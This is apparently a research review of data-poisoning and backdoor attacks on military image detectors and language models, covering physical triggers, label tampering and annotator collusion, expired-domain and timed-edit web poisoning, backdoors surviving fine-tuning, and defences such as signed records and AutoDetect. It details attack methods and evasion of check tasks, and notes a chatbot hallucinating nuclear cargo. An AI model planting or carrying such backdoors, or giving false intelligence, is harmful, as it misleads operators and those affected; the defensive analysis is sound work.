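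The labels are correct for the full-size images that the annotator saw, but a label is missing from the version that the detector receives. In effect, this is dirty-label poisoning that a person checking the full-size images can't spot. That helps explain why so few images were enough. The 20 altered images made up 0.14% of the training set, and in three runs with carefully chosen images, YOLOv4 missed the shirt's wearer between 90% and 94% of the time. The test used 16 videos of real people in real shirts, indoors and outdoors, so it is better evidence about physical triggers than tests that paste squares into image files. The attack didn't always carry over to other detector designs. Images made for YOLOv4 succeeded only 36% of the time against CenterNet.

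To use TransCAB, an attacker needs pixel-level access to the images and must know the size to which the software shrinks them. Shrinking each image in two steps, with a random size in between, defeats the attack. The nearest equivalent in the field would be the tank under netting that annotators overlook, if a marking on it stayed visible.

### Everyday objects as triggers

Ordinary objects can act as triggers without any pixel editing, but the available evidence involves false labels. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched two large public photograph collections for objects that often appear beside other things. Jeans appear with guitars, motorcycles and umbrellas, and wheels appear with ten classes that include tanks. The team gave pictures containing the chosen object a false class and trained classifiers on them along with the other pictures.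 When 20% of the training images were relabelled this way, the classifiers assigned the false class to pictures containing the object 68% of the time on average, and their accuracy on other pictures fell from 79% to 72%.

In classifiers without the backdoor, the same objects produced the false class 0% of the time. This fits the argument that a correctly labelled marking has little effect, but it is weak evidence about rings on trucks. Wenger and colleagues deliberately chose objects that appear with many classes, such as jeans, whereas a ring that appears only on trucks is associated with a single class.

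Ordinary training can create backdoor-like faults by accident. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examined 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 weaknesses that an attacker could exploit much like a planted backdoor. Finding such a weakness in a military detector would therefore not prove that anyone had poisoned it. An opponent would struggle to use these accidental faults without a copy of the detector to search, and the faults may not correspond to anything a crew could paint on a vehicle.

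### Share or number of poisoned images

Researchers usually report poisoned images as a share of the training set. Adding ordinary images lowers that share, but it makes the detector safer only to the extent that those images weaken the trigger. They may do little when the poisoned images have false labels, because a million frames of tanks without a printed square contain no information about what the square means. Ordinary images should matter more when the labels are correct, because every ordinary frame of a truck or tank trains the detector to rely on shape. In the model with the ring, the result depends on the share of trucks that carry one.

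Research on chatbot language models suggests that the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the training data. In October 2025 the AI developer Anthropic published a study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest (Davies and Gal, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the dataset, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that cause low-stakes behaviour.

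The study leaves open whether its result holds for detectors. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, so whoever writes a poisoned document supplies both the trigger and the response to it. Doing the same to a detector would require control of both the picture and the label, which an opponent who can only change the scene doesn't have. A painted trigger also looks different from every distance and angle, while a written one can be identical every time.

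Experiments on detectors haven't established whether an attack's success depends on the share of training images that are poisoned or on their number. When Cheng and colleagues raised the share of COCO's training images they altered from 1% to 5%, the number also rose, from about 1,200 to 5,900. TNO got weak results with a high share but only a few hundred poisoned images, which is only weak evidence that the number matters. A proper test would keep the number of poisoned images fixed while increasing the number of clean ones.

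For a collection as large as Ukraine's, it matters a great deal whether poisoning a detector takes 1% of the dataset, which would be 50,000 frames, or a fixed number of images, such as 250. If curators kept one frame a second, a ten-minute drone pass over one marked vehicle would yield 600 frames. At that rate, 50,000 frames would take about 84 passes, and 250 would take less than half of one. If curators instead thinned out near-duplicates and kept five frames from each pass, 50,000 frames would take 10,000 passes and 250 would take 50.

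The variety of the frames may also matter. *TransCAB* reports success rates of 94% and 59% for two randomly chosen sets of 20 images. The weaker set had more people with their backs to the camera, which hid the bear on the shirt, and its images covered the scenes less evenly. By that standard, 600 frames of one truck on one road would be a poor set of poisoned images even if curators kept every one.

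## Tampering with the labelling of images

Several people and programs handle each label before a detector trains on it. The client writes a guide that defines each class and specifies what to box, and a contractor recruits the annotators. Labelling software shows them the frames, often with suggested boxes. A reviewer checks some or all of their work, and the software saves the labels in files that engineers later load for training. An insider, or an intruder with an insider's password, could interfere at any of these steps.

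| Access to | Possible change | Labels affected |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator's account | Swap a class, leave out a box or draw it badly | The frames assigned to that person |
| A reviewer's account | Approve false labels or "correct" true ones | Everything the reviewer checks |
| The labelling software | Alter the suggested boxes, or save something other than what the annotator drew | Every frame that passes through it |
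| The stored label files | Rewrite labels in bulk | The whole collection |
| The class guide | Change what annotators box or what they call it | The work of every annotator who follows it |

The class guide, which tells annotators how to label each type of object, is the least obvious target. Suppose an adversary adds a rule that annotators should skip any vehicle more than half covered by netting. The rule sounds sensible because such vehicles are hard to identify. Honest annotators would then leave thousands of netted tanks without bounding boxes, and comparing their work would not reveal the tampering because they would all agree.

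Label files are easy to alter in bulk. Many formats store each object as one line of text, with a class number and four numbers for the bounding box, so a short program can change thousands of labels after the last human check. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) rates annotation files as highly exposed to label swapping, along with the files that list the data and divide it into training and test sets. He based this rating on judgement rather than measurement.

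Some label changes are easier than others to mistake for honest errors. Annotators easily miss small or crowded objects, according to *Universal Noise Annotation* (2023), so a deleted box may look like an oversight. Small shifts in a box also look like honest errors, but they do little damage if they are random. In *Narrowing the Gap* (2022), random shifts of typically 5% of the object's width left two detectors with about 96% of their original mAP. A consistent error could do more damage. *ShrinkBox* (2025) describes an attack on driver-assistance systems that estimate a car's distance from the height of its box. If the estimate is inversely proportional to height, a box that is 20% too short makes the car seem 25% farther away. The attack also requires a patch in the image, so access to the labels alone isn't enough.

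### Random and targeted changes

Zhu and colleagues found that a detector's confidence in randomly mislabelled objects tended to stay low during training, while its confidence in correctly labelled ones rose. The damage from random errors also depends on the type of model. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), changing 20% of the labels at random lowered the accuracy of a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, by less than 1 point on two sets of small images, while two linear models lost noticeably more.

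As with decoys, labelling errors do more harm when they fall on similar images. *Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3* (2020) compared two ways of removing 25% of the bounding boxes from drone footage. When the missing boxes were scattered, the detector's scores fell, but it still learned to recognise drones. When boxes were missing from consecutive frames, it did much worse, because the training set no longer had labelled examples of the drone in certain poses. A saboteur could get the same effect by deleting every box around one type of vehicle seen from one side.

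Dahme tested targeted relabelling on recordings of traffic noise. His program identified the type of vehicle in about 9,600 sound clips, 84% of them of cars and less than 3% of trucks. He relabelled 48 truck clips as "car", which was 0.5% of the data but about 26% of the truck clips in the training set. The program then identified 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

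The size of this effect is open to doubt. Dahme counts about 182 trucks in the training set but reports relabelling 192 of them in another run. In the main run, nearly three quarters of the truck labels were still correct, so a program that could tell trucks from cars should still have recognised most trucks. He acknowledges that the small number of trucks partly explains the result, and tested only one compact program.

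His argument about testing is sounder. If trucks make up 3% of the test data, getting every truck wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most 3 points. Detectors are somewhat better protected because mAP gives each class equal weight. With 20 classes, losing one that used to score 60 lowers mAP by 3 points, however rare the class is, and its separate score drops to zero. Liezenga and colleagues expect testers to notice such a complete failure, but testers might miss it if someone had also falsified the test labels.

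### Backdoors made with labels alone

A backdoor avoids such an obvious failure. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) describes a way to plant one in an image classifier even if the trigger never appears in the training images.

Their method, FLIP, starts by training a model on pictures that do contain the trigger and have false labels, and recording how its weights change. It then searches for labels that would make unaltered pictures change the weights in almost the same way. At each step it tries to reduce this quantity:

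mismatch = ‖w₁ − w₂‖² ÷ ‖w₁ − w₀‖²

Here w₀ is the set of weights before a training step, w₁ the weights after a step on pictures with the trigger, and w₂ the weights after a step on unaltered pictures with the new labels. The search produces graded labels, such as 60% deer and 40% truck. The attacker then picks the pictures whose graded labels put a wrong class furthest ahead of the correct one, and labels them as that wrong class.

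In the main test, on CIFAR-10, the attacker wanted trucks with a faint wave pattern to be classified as deer. Changing 1,000 labels, 2% of the total, achieved this 99.4% of the time and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than 2 percentage points. Relabelling randomly chosen trucks took roughly ten times as many changes. Relabelling the pictures that most resembled the trigger also took about ten times as many, which suggests that FLIP relies on something less obvious than visual likeness. FLIP largely failed when the trigger was three altered pixels, succeeding only 29.9% of the time even after 1,500 label changes.

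Dey and Islam (2026) independently reproduced part of this in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*. They changed 1,500 labels and got a 99.7% success rate with the wave pattern, almost the same as the original. With a small black-and-white patch, however, they got 32.4%, compared with 99.9% in the original study. Jha and colleagues describe a patch in each corner of the picture, while Dey and Islam report a patch of only nine pixels, which might explain some of the gap. Of the 1,500 false labels, 1,297 were on trucks, so about 26% of trucks had the wrong label, compared with 3% of all images.

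Researchers disagree about how much a FLIP attacker has to know about the victim's model. Jha and colleagues report that labels designed for one network worked 98% of the time on a larger, related one. When the victim retrained only the last layer of a large pretrained model, the rate was 40%. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, found FLIP highly sensitive to the victim's network. In their tests on six datasets, reaching a success rate of just 50% often lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

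One attack lets the attacker choose a trigger that already occurs in the data, such as a certain background colour. A generative network learns this variation, and the attacker relabels the pictures that show it most strongly. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed about 225 false labels, worked 97.9% of the time and lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. But to set off the backdoor, the attacker has to run each new picture through the generative network before the victim's model receives it, which an army can't do to frames from an enemy drone's camera.

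#### A label-only attack on detectors

Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, planted a backdoor in detectors with a trigger that needs no digital editing in training or in use. The trigger was an arrangement of two objects, a person under an open umbrella. They found it in 1,779 COCO images, 1.5% of the training set, and either changed the person's class to "stop sign" or deleted the person's box. They then trained YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv8 on the unaltered images with the changed labels.

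The team tested the detectors on phone videos of real people with real umbrellas. In six videos with varied light, angles and distances of up to 17 metres, the attack worked in 95.7% to 100% of frames. In three more, where the umbrella moved around, it worked in 95% to 98% of frames on average. Umbrellas held in other positions set off the backdoor by mistake in about 0.5% to 4% of frames on average, and in 11% in the worst case. The detectors' mAP on ordinary images fell by no more than 0.9 points, counting any box that overlapped the object by at least half.

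Like the T-shirt videos in *TransCAB*, this test used a physical trigger, but it included only a few people and umbrellas and no aerial images. The attacker also can't add examples, so the arrangement must already be common in the data. Zhao and colleagues found that the attack became reliable only when more than 0.9% of the images contained the arrangement, which would be more than 45,000 frames in a collection of 5 million. A military opponent would need an arrangement that its enemy's drones film that often, perhaps a truck beside a certain kind of trailer, and that its own troops could recreate later.

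### Several annotators per frame

Many labelling projects give each frame to several annotators and keep the majority's answer. Suppose the project draws three annotators at random from a large pool, and a share *c* of the pool has agreed to give the same false answer. The false answer wins if at least two of the three are in on it:

P(false majority) = 3*c*²(1 − *c*) + *c*³

If 10% of the annotator pool collude and three randomly chosen annotators label each frame by majority vote, the colluders decide the label on 2.8% of the frames they want to falsify (3 × 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.001 = 0.028). That share would be 10% with one annotator per frame and 0.9% with five.

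These are small shares compared with what the attacks above required. To mislabel 26% of the trucks, as in the FLIP reproduction, colluders would have to make up about a third of the pool. Even then they couldn't choose which trucks to mislabel, and FLIP depends heavily on that choice.

In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) suggests that 3% to 5% of annotators working together could significantly alter a model's behaviour. He cites FLIP in support, but FLIP's percentages are shares of labels, not of annotators. If 5% of the pool colluded and each frame had three annotators, the colluders would decide the labels of only 0.7% of the frames they targeted.

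The calculation no longer holds if annotators can choose their tasks, as Hershkovitz notes that workers on some crowdsourcing platforms do. Two colluders who pick the same frame can always outvote the third annotator, and one person with two accounts can do this alone. Majority voting is also weaker against missing boxes, because honest annotators miss objects too. If each honest annotator overlooks a netted tank 20% of the time, a majority of three misses it in 10.4% of cases. If a tenth of the pool deliberately leaves such tanks out, this rises to 19.1%.

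### Hidden check tasks

Contractors can also mix in check tasks, which are frames whose correct labels they already know. These expose an annotator whose work is generally poor much sooner than one who falsifies a single rare class.

Suppose 5% of tasks are checks, and a saboteur labels everything correctly except air defence launchers, which appear in 2% of both checks and ordinary tasks. The chance that any given task exposes the saboteur is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. After 1,000 tasks:

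P(not caught) = (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

By then, the saboteur would have put false labels on about 19 frames of launchers outside the checks. The chance of escaping detection drops to 5% after 3,000 tasks. But this holds only if the contractor acts on a single wrong answer, which would also mean dismissing many honest people. If it takes two wrong answers to raise suspicion, the saboteur has a 74% chance of getting through the first 1,000 tasks.

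The contractor can catch more saboteurs with the same number of checks by including launchers in more of them. If launchers appeared in half of the check tasks, the chance of being caught would rise to 2.5% per task, and only 8% of saboteurs would complete 100 tasks undetected. This requires a stock of reliably labelled launcher pictures, and the client would have to tell the contractor which classes matter most.

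Labels also need controls such as access logs and signed records, because check tasks and extra annotators do not protect them from someone who rewrites the files after annotation.

### Carelessness, fraud and sabotage

Military labelling has sometimes relied on the same anonymous workforce as commercial projects. The Intercept reported in 2019 that Google had used gig workers on the Figure Eight platform to label images for Project Maven. Such outsourcing gives more people access to the labels, but the report did not allege that any of the workers had falsified their work.

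Contractors have also left project files exposed. In June 2025 Business Insider found confidential training documents from the labelling company Scale AI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. They covered commercial AI work for clients such as Google, Meta and xAI, not military imagery, and included lists of workers suspected of cheating. If such files included a guide to the label classes, a saboteur could use it to choose plausible mistakes, though read access alone wouldn't let an outsider change labels.

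Careless and dishonest work is common on crowdsourcing platforms. Hershkovitz cites a study by Ahler and colleagues in which 25% to 35% of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk looked suspicious or unreliable, though he notes that these weren't necessarily malicious. Someone who wants to be paid without doing the work has no reason to single out one class. If they get half of all tasks wrong and 5% of tasks are checks, they fail a check about once every 40 tasks, compared with once every 1,000 for the saboteur in the earlier example. A contractor's success in catching cheats is therefore weak evidence that it would catch a saboteur.

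There appears to be no public case of a state sabotaging the labels of a military training set. Hershkovitz describes how an intelligence service could place an agent with a contractor or in a foreign laboratory, but none of the four main cases in his study involves label sabotage. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI/ML Training Data*, an entry in a catalogue of cyber techniques funded by the US National Security Agency, lists label flipping among the ways to attack AI on space missions. It defines the technique but reports no instance of it. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that no state has tried, since an army that discovered such sabotage would have good reason to keep it secret, and a careful saboteur's changes might be indistinguishable from an annotator's mistakes.

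## Forged images, borrowed datasets and pretrained models

An opponent who can't reach an army's annotators may still compromise its detectors through outside material, which developers use because real pictures of enemy equipment are scarce. Public datasets contain many labelled birds and stop signs but few air defence launchers. A model pretrained on everyday photographs still helps because it can already detect edges, textures and outlines, so developers only have to teach it the new classes.

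Using a pretrained model can greatly reduce the number of images needed for training. Liezenga and colleagues started from pretrained detectors and reached F1 scores above 94% with fewer than 1,500 images, before they poisoned anything. The images were fairly easy, but a detector trained from scratch on so few would probably do much worse. The TNO team also says that this reliance on outside material makes poisoning a greater threat to military AI.

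### Forged satellite and drone pictures

A forger can generate a whole overhead picture, edit a real one, or, most simply, give a real one a false date or place. Developers train a common type of image generator to remove random noise that they have added to real pictures. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a written description or a rough map of the intended roads and buildings. For an edit, the user marks one area, such as an empty aircraft stand, and the generator fills in only that area to match its surroundings. A forger can make the same edit with ordinary photo-editing software, but it takes longer.

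A forger has few details to get right in a satellite picture. At half a metre per pixel, a tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide covers about 98 pixels. A picture of an area ten kilometres square has 400 million, so adding a tank changes about one pixel in four million, not counting its shadow. But the shadow's direction has to match the others, and another satellite may have photographed the same ground that day, which could expose the forgery.

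On 4 April 2026, the satellite company Planet Labs told customers that the US government had asked all imagery providers to withhold pictures of the Middle East conflict area indefinitely, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Planet applied its own halt retroactively from 8 March, out of concern that adversaries might use the pictures to target allied troops and civilians. The halt left journalists with fewer real pictures to check suspicious ones against, and a developer collecting training images from the web would have had the same difficulty.

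A fake image that misleads thousands of readers reaches a detector only if someone collects it for training and an annotator labels it. An army that trains only on footage from its own drones won't come across it, but developers who search the web might. Both TNO studies used vehicle pictures from the web, so a forgery could enter a training set this way, though that isn't evidence that one has. Proving that a particular fake had entered a military training set would require a list of the images in the set, which an army has good reason to keep secret. Journalists who expose a fake establish that it circulated, but usually not whether it was used for training.

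Even in a training set, a forged picture may do little harm. In its camouflage experiment, TNO deliberately trained a detector on artificially edited pictures, and the detector improved. A convincing fake labelled "tank" adds another picture of a tank, as a perfect decoy would, and a picture from which a forger has erased an aircraft adds another example of empty concrete.

Forged pictures would do more damage where real ones are scarce. Suppose an army is about to introduce a new rocket launcher and releases generated pictures of it with a false cabin and too few wheels. The other side's detector can still learn the true shape if its developers also have fifty real pictures, but if they have none, it learns only the false shape and may miss the launcher when it first appears. The detector could also come to recognize the launcher by a flaw that all the fakes share, such as the fine texture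 left by the generator if every picture came from the same one.

Commercial satellite feeds would be a more direct route. An opinion article in the trade magazine Via Satellite (2025) argues that adversaries can insert misleading pictures into the cloud services and bulk feeds that supply armed forces. It warns that this could confuse object classification and falsify change detection, in which software compares pictures of one place taken at different times. A customer that stored the feed would also add the altered pictures to its training archive. But the attacker would have to break into the provider's systems or intercept the delivery, which is far harder than posting a fake online. The customer's own annotators would also still choose the labels.

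### Expired links and timed edits

Large web image collections often take their captions automatically from the pages where the images appeared. Someone who posts a picture of a truck captioned "tank" therefore supplies both the image and its false label, without an annotator's account. But the poster can't be sure that anyone will collect the page. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to remove that uncertainty.

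One way to poison a borrowed dataset uses expired web addresses. Publishers of large datasets often release a list of links and captions instead of the pictures, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. LAION-5B, for example, lists about five billion pictures. Developers then download the pictures from the original sites, perhaps years after the publisher saw them. If a site's domain name has expired by then, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the developer see different pictures.

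The researchers measured how much of ten image datasets a buyer could control by purchasing expired domains. Three were collections of faces, and seven paired images with captions. The team looked up every domain from each of two data centres in May and again in August 2022, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. It then checked whether a registrar was offering the name for sale. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images at about 0.15 cents each.

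Earlier experiments had shown that poisoning 0.01% of an unchecked dataset could be enough for some attacks, but those attackers could change captions as well as images. The buyer of an expired domain can change only the images, because the captions are already in the published list. The buyer can still create false labels by choosing domains whose captions suit the attack. If an image is captioned "army truck", for example, the buyer can put a picture of a tank at its address.

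Sixty dollars may have bought 40,000 images in 2022, but probably very few of armoured vehicles. The cheapest domains host whatever their former owners put there, and many of the captions that mention a tank will be about fish tanks or water tanks.

The other method is to time an edit. Wikipedia's volunteers revert vandalism within a few minutes on average, so an edit made at a random time rarely survives into the periodic copies that developers train on. But the copying process takes articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out to the minute when it will reach a given page. An edit made just before then gets into the copy and stays there after volunteers have corrected the live page. The team calls this frontrunning. Image detectors would be vulnerable to a similar attack if their developers took labels from a map that volunteers can edit and copied it on a known schedule,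 because an attacker could relabel an airfield shortly before the copy.

Carlini and colleagues showed that both attacks were feasible but did not poison the datasets, and they knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind. Hershkovitz nevertheless lists "Wikipedia and LAION Attacks (2023)" among four prominent real-world cases, none of which involves a military image detector. The other three are the manipulation of a Microsoft chatbot by its users, a pro-Russian propaganda network, and a research study on dosing the drug warfarin.

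The cost figures are now out of date. After the team's warning, six of the ten datasets added a hash for each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so that developers can reject a substituted picture. The team also provided patches for the most popular download tool and told Wikipedia about the timing problem. But checking hashes also rejects pictures that a website has harmlessly resized or compressed, which may tempt developers to ignore the hashes, and it can't detect a picture that was already false when its hash was made. Lists without hashes probably become easier to poison over time, since the older datasets in the study had more expired domains.

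Datasets like LAION contain captions but no bounding boxes, so they are mainly useful for pretraining a detector. To affect the finished detector, a substituted picture would have to change the pretrained model, and that change would have to persist through the army's own training.

### Backdoors after fine-tuning

Engineers adapt a pretrained model by training it further on their own images, which is called fine-tuning. If those images never contain the trigger, training has little reason to remove a backdoor. The two-clue model from the example of the painted ring shows why. With a trigger in place of the ring:

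evidence for "truck" = *a* × shape + *b* × trigger

A tank's shape counts as −1, so a tank carrying the trigger scores −*a* + *b*, and the backdoor works as long as *b* is larger than *a*. As with the ring, fine-tuning on clean images raises *a* but doesn't change *b*.

In this model, enough fine-tuning eventually defeats the backdoor, but it takes a long time. The probability that the detector gives the correct class of a clean image is:

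*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*))

Each image raises *a* in proportion to 1 − *p*, so the steps shrink as the detector improves. Adding them up gives the amount of training needed to bring *a* from zero to a given value:

training needed ∝ e^*a* + *a* − 1

Suppose the borrowed model has *a* = 3 and *b* = 6. It already gives the correct class a probability of 95%. To overcome the trigger, *a* has to pass 6, where that probability is 99.75%. Getting from 3 to 6 takes about 17 times as much training as getting from 0 to 3. Engineers who watch only the score on clean images would probably stop well before then, because they would see hardly any improvement.

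A trigger that makes a detector report an object on empty ground should last longer, since there is no vehicle whose shape contradicts the false detection. In BadDet, further training on clean photographs removed most of the misclassification but hardly any of the phantom people, which fits this prediction. BadDet attributes the result to a mismatch between the two datasets' class definitions, which may also have contributed.

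In a real network, the same weights help to recognise both triggers and ordinary shapes, so training on clean images can disturb a backdoor by accident. The effect presumably depends on how many layers the engineers adjust and how different the new images are. Both of BadDet's datasets consisted of everyday colour photographs. Adapting the same model to thermal footage from a drone would change it more, and a pattern printed in colour might not show up on a thermal camera.

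Changing the classes also makes the attack harder. Both of BadDet's datasets had a "person" class, so the attacker's target class still existed after fine-tuning. An army that wants to tell a T-72 from a howitzer usually has to replace the final layer, which assigns the classes. The new layer starts with no deliberate link between the trigger and any class, and training on clean images doesn't create one. The attacker would have to corrupt the earlier layers, for example by making them produce the same features for any object with the trigger as for bare ground. A new final layer would then probably treat the object as background, whatever its classes were.

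The supplier of a pretrained model is well placed to plant a backdoor in it, because the supplier controls all of the pretraining. The most effective attack in *BadDet+* required that control. A borrowed model could therefore carry a stronger backdoor than poisoned images alone would produce, but the attacker can't know in advance how much of the backdoor will survive an army's fine-tuning.

A public model can also help an opponent evade a detector without poisoning any data. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which researchers altered satellite images to fool one classifier and then tried them on others. Images altered to fool AlexNet, an early network, also lowered the accuracy of deeper networks, by varying amounts. An opponent that knows which public model an army started from has a rough copy of the army's detector, and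 could test paint schemes on it before painting any trucks. These tests would be less reliable the more the army had fine-tuned its own version.

### Chatbot evidence in military warnings

Several warnings to the armed forces in 2026 are based on evidence about language models. In a Breaking Defense opinion article, *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, analyst Mark Ginsberg argues that the US military concentrates on spotting fake images and video while adversaries contaminate the models its analysts use to judge what is real.

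His best evidence is an audit of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used to train many AI models. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found material in the archive from the Pravda network, a pro-Kremlin operation that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. It also found material from the Russian broadcaster RT and from Glassbridge, an influence operation close to the Chinese government. One major model repeated some of this content almost word for word. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* cites a study that describes the Pravda network's activity as a coordinated attempt to manipulate AI models, which, if right, makes it poisoning and not just contamination.

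An image detector doesn't learn from news articles, however, so false text about a war can't move a bounding box or change a class name unless developers turn that text into labels. Ginsberg also warns about AI assistants that analyse satellite imagery, where the concern is more plausible. Such an assistant combines image recognition with a language model, so it might find the right vehicles and still give a distorted account of what they are doing.

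Ginsberg also says that the UK AI Security Institute has published evidence of hostile content in the training data of widely used models. He seems to mean the 250-document study described earlier, but the researchers planted those documents themselves to test a vulnerability and did not discover enemy material. According to ExecutiveGov, the models responded with gibberish to the trigger word "sudo". ExecutiveGov also overstates the study by saying that posting 250 documents online would be enough to poison a language model of any size. The study tested only a limited range of sizes, and a document posted online may never enter a training set, which is the problem that Carlini and colleagues set out to solve.

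Ginsberg's claim that full retraining is the only fix does not fully apply to object detectors, since further training alone removed most of BadDet's misclassification backdoor. Ginsberg says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered the problem in its own systems.

In *The Data Is the Target*, Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco (2026) warn about threats to the data that an AI system analyses as well as the data it trains on. They argue that AI systems that help commanders make decisions become both more useful and more exposed as they take in more data, and that attackers can use AI to produce synthetic imagery and forged documents to use against them. A forged picture fed to such a system can therefore mislead a commander without changing any detector. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, published the article on 19 November, and Homeland Security Newswire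 reposted it.

Bresnick and Probasco illustrate the risk of mixing public sources with secret signals intelligence by citing an American operation against a Chinese ship. A US military analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship, and its answer, which drew on both kinds of source, led to a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Warplanes were already in the air when officials realised the mistake, according to The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo*, which relays a CNN report. CNN attributes the error to a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made something up, and mentions neither planted data nor an image detector. The incident isn't a case of poisoning, but it shows how far a military operation can advance on a false answer before anyone checks it.

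There is less independent evidence than the number of warnings suggests. Breaking Defense and ExecutiveGov both rely on the 250-document study. Defense One (2024) reported on an earlier paper that quoted Carlini and colleagues on poisoning and warned against bringing commercial models into military operations. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a report by the think tank IAPS, is more explicit about the limits of the evidence. It lists data poisoning among failures that researchers have seen in experiments with advanced AI models and that could plausibly affect military systems.

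*The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, deals with satellite image analysis instead and cites the backdoor experiments on satellite classifiers mentioned earlier.

Some American writers see poisoning as an opportunity as well as a threat. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, published in June 2025 by the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, proposes that the United States covertly poison the training data of adversaries' military AI. It names China and Russia as adversaries that increasingly rely on such systems for reconnaissance and targeting, and mentions false labels and backdoors as common poisoning techniques. The article argues for a policy and does not describe an actual operation.

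## Detecting poisoned data and limiting the damage

An army can look for poisoning in its records, its images and its trained detectors. It can also train detectors in a way that limits the harm and test them on trusted images. Each defence misses attacks that another would catch. Most don't help against decoys, because a photograph of an inflatable tank is an unaltered photograph.

| Defence | Can catch | Misses |
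|---|---|---|
| Signed records | Pixels or labels that someone changed after signing; substituted web images | False labels signed by the annotator; decoys and painted markings |
| Image inspection | Visible patches pasted into image files | False labels without a patch; decoys |
| Model inspection | Patch backdoors, including those in borrowed models | Ordinary mislabelling; decoys; probably triggers made of everyday objects |
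| Robust training | A few poisoned images of any kind | Poisoning on a large scale; decoys that many flights film |
| Tests on trusted images | Wrong classes, overlooked vehicle types, decoys marked as tanks | Backdoors whose trigger is not in the test |

### Signed records

The main official advice on protecting training data is the US National Security Agency's (NSA's) *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It was published on 22 May 2025 and recommends keeping a signed record of every change to the data. The advice is not binding, but CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors and owners of national security systems to review it.

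The record relies on hashes, the file fingerprints described earlier. When an image arrives, the archive calculates its hash, and someone signs the hash with a private digital key. Anyone who later corrects a label or crops the picture signs the new version, and the record keeps both. New entries go at the end, and nobody can rewrite an old one without leaving a trace. Engineers check the record before each training run. The NSA advises them to abort the run and audit the whole database if the record fails the check.

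If an intruder changes "tank" to "truck" in 10,000 lines of a label file, the file no longer matches its signed hash, so the next check exposes the change, however plausible each false label looks. False labels that an annotator enters through their own account would pass the check, because their signatures are valid. But the record shows which labels came from that account, so once engineers suspect the annotator, they can remove those labels and retrain on the rest.

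A signature can show only whether data has changed since it was signed. If a customer bought drone footage from a company such as Enabled Intelligence and signed it on delivery, the signature wouldn't reveal earlier tampering. Similarly, according to the NSA guidance, content credentials, which are signed notes attached to a picture that list its origin and edits, don't establish that the content is "true". Even if a drone signed every frame at the moment of recording, a frame showing an inflatable decoy tank would still have an accurate record of its origin and edits.

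For borrowed datasets and models, the guidance suggests asking the supplier to certify that they are free from known compromised data, but a supplier unaware of a backdoor could honestly do so. For pictures collected directly from the web, it suggests trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. That would stop someone who had bought a few expired domains, but not a forged battlefield picture that went viral, because many sites would repeat it with the same false caption.

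### Inspecting images with AutoDetect

Software can also search the images for signs of tampering. Liezenga and colleagues designed AutoDetect to find patches like the coloured square in their attack on military vehicles. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs rebuilds ordinary scenes fairly well but makes larger errors on unfamiliar patterns, so a patch should stand out.

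1. The team trained the autoencoder on COCO's everyday photographs.
2. It then ran a small set of clean images from the collection under inspection through the autoencoder and measured the error at every pixel. It averaged these errors over every window of 25 by 25 pixels and fitted a bell curve to the averages.
3. For each suspect image, it found the window with the largest average error.
4. It flagged the image if that error lay far enough up the bell curve, for example above the 95% mark.

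A user would have to measure AutoDetect's false alarm rate separately on clean images, because the 95% mark does not imply a rate of 5%. An image of 320 by 320 pixels contains 87,616 such windows, and AutoDetect compares the worst of them with clean windows of every kind.

Liezenga and colleagues report the results as AUROC, which is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen poisoned image a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect method has an AUROC of 1, and guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

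| Method | Military vehicles (MilCivVeh) | COCO | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.941 | 0.965 | 0.970 |
| PAD | 0.902 | 0.633 | 0.725 |
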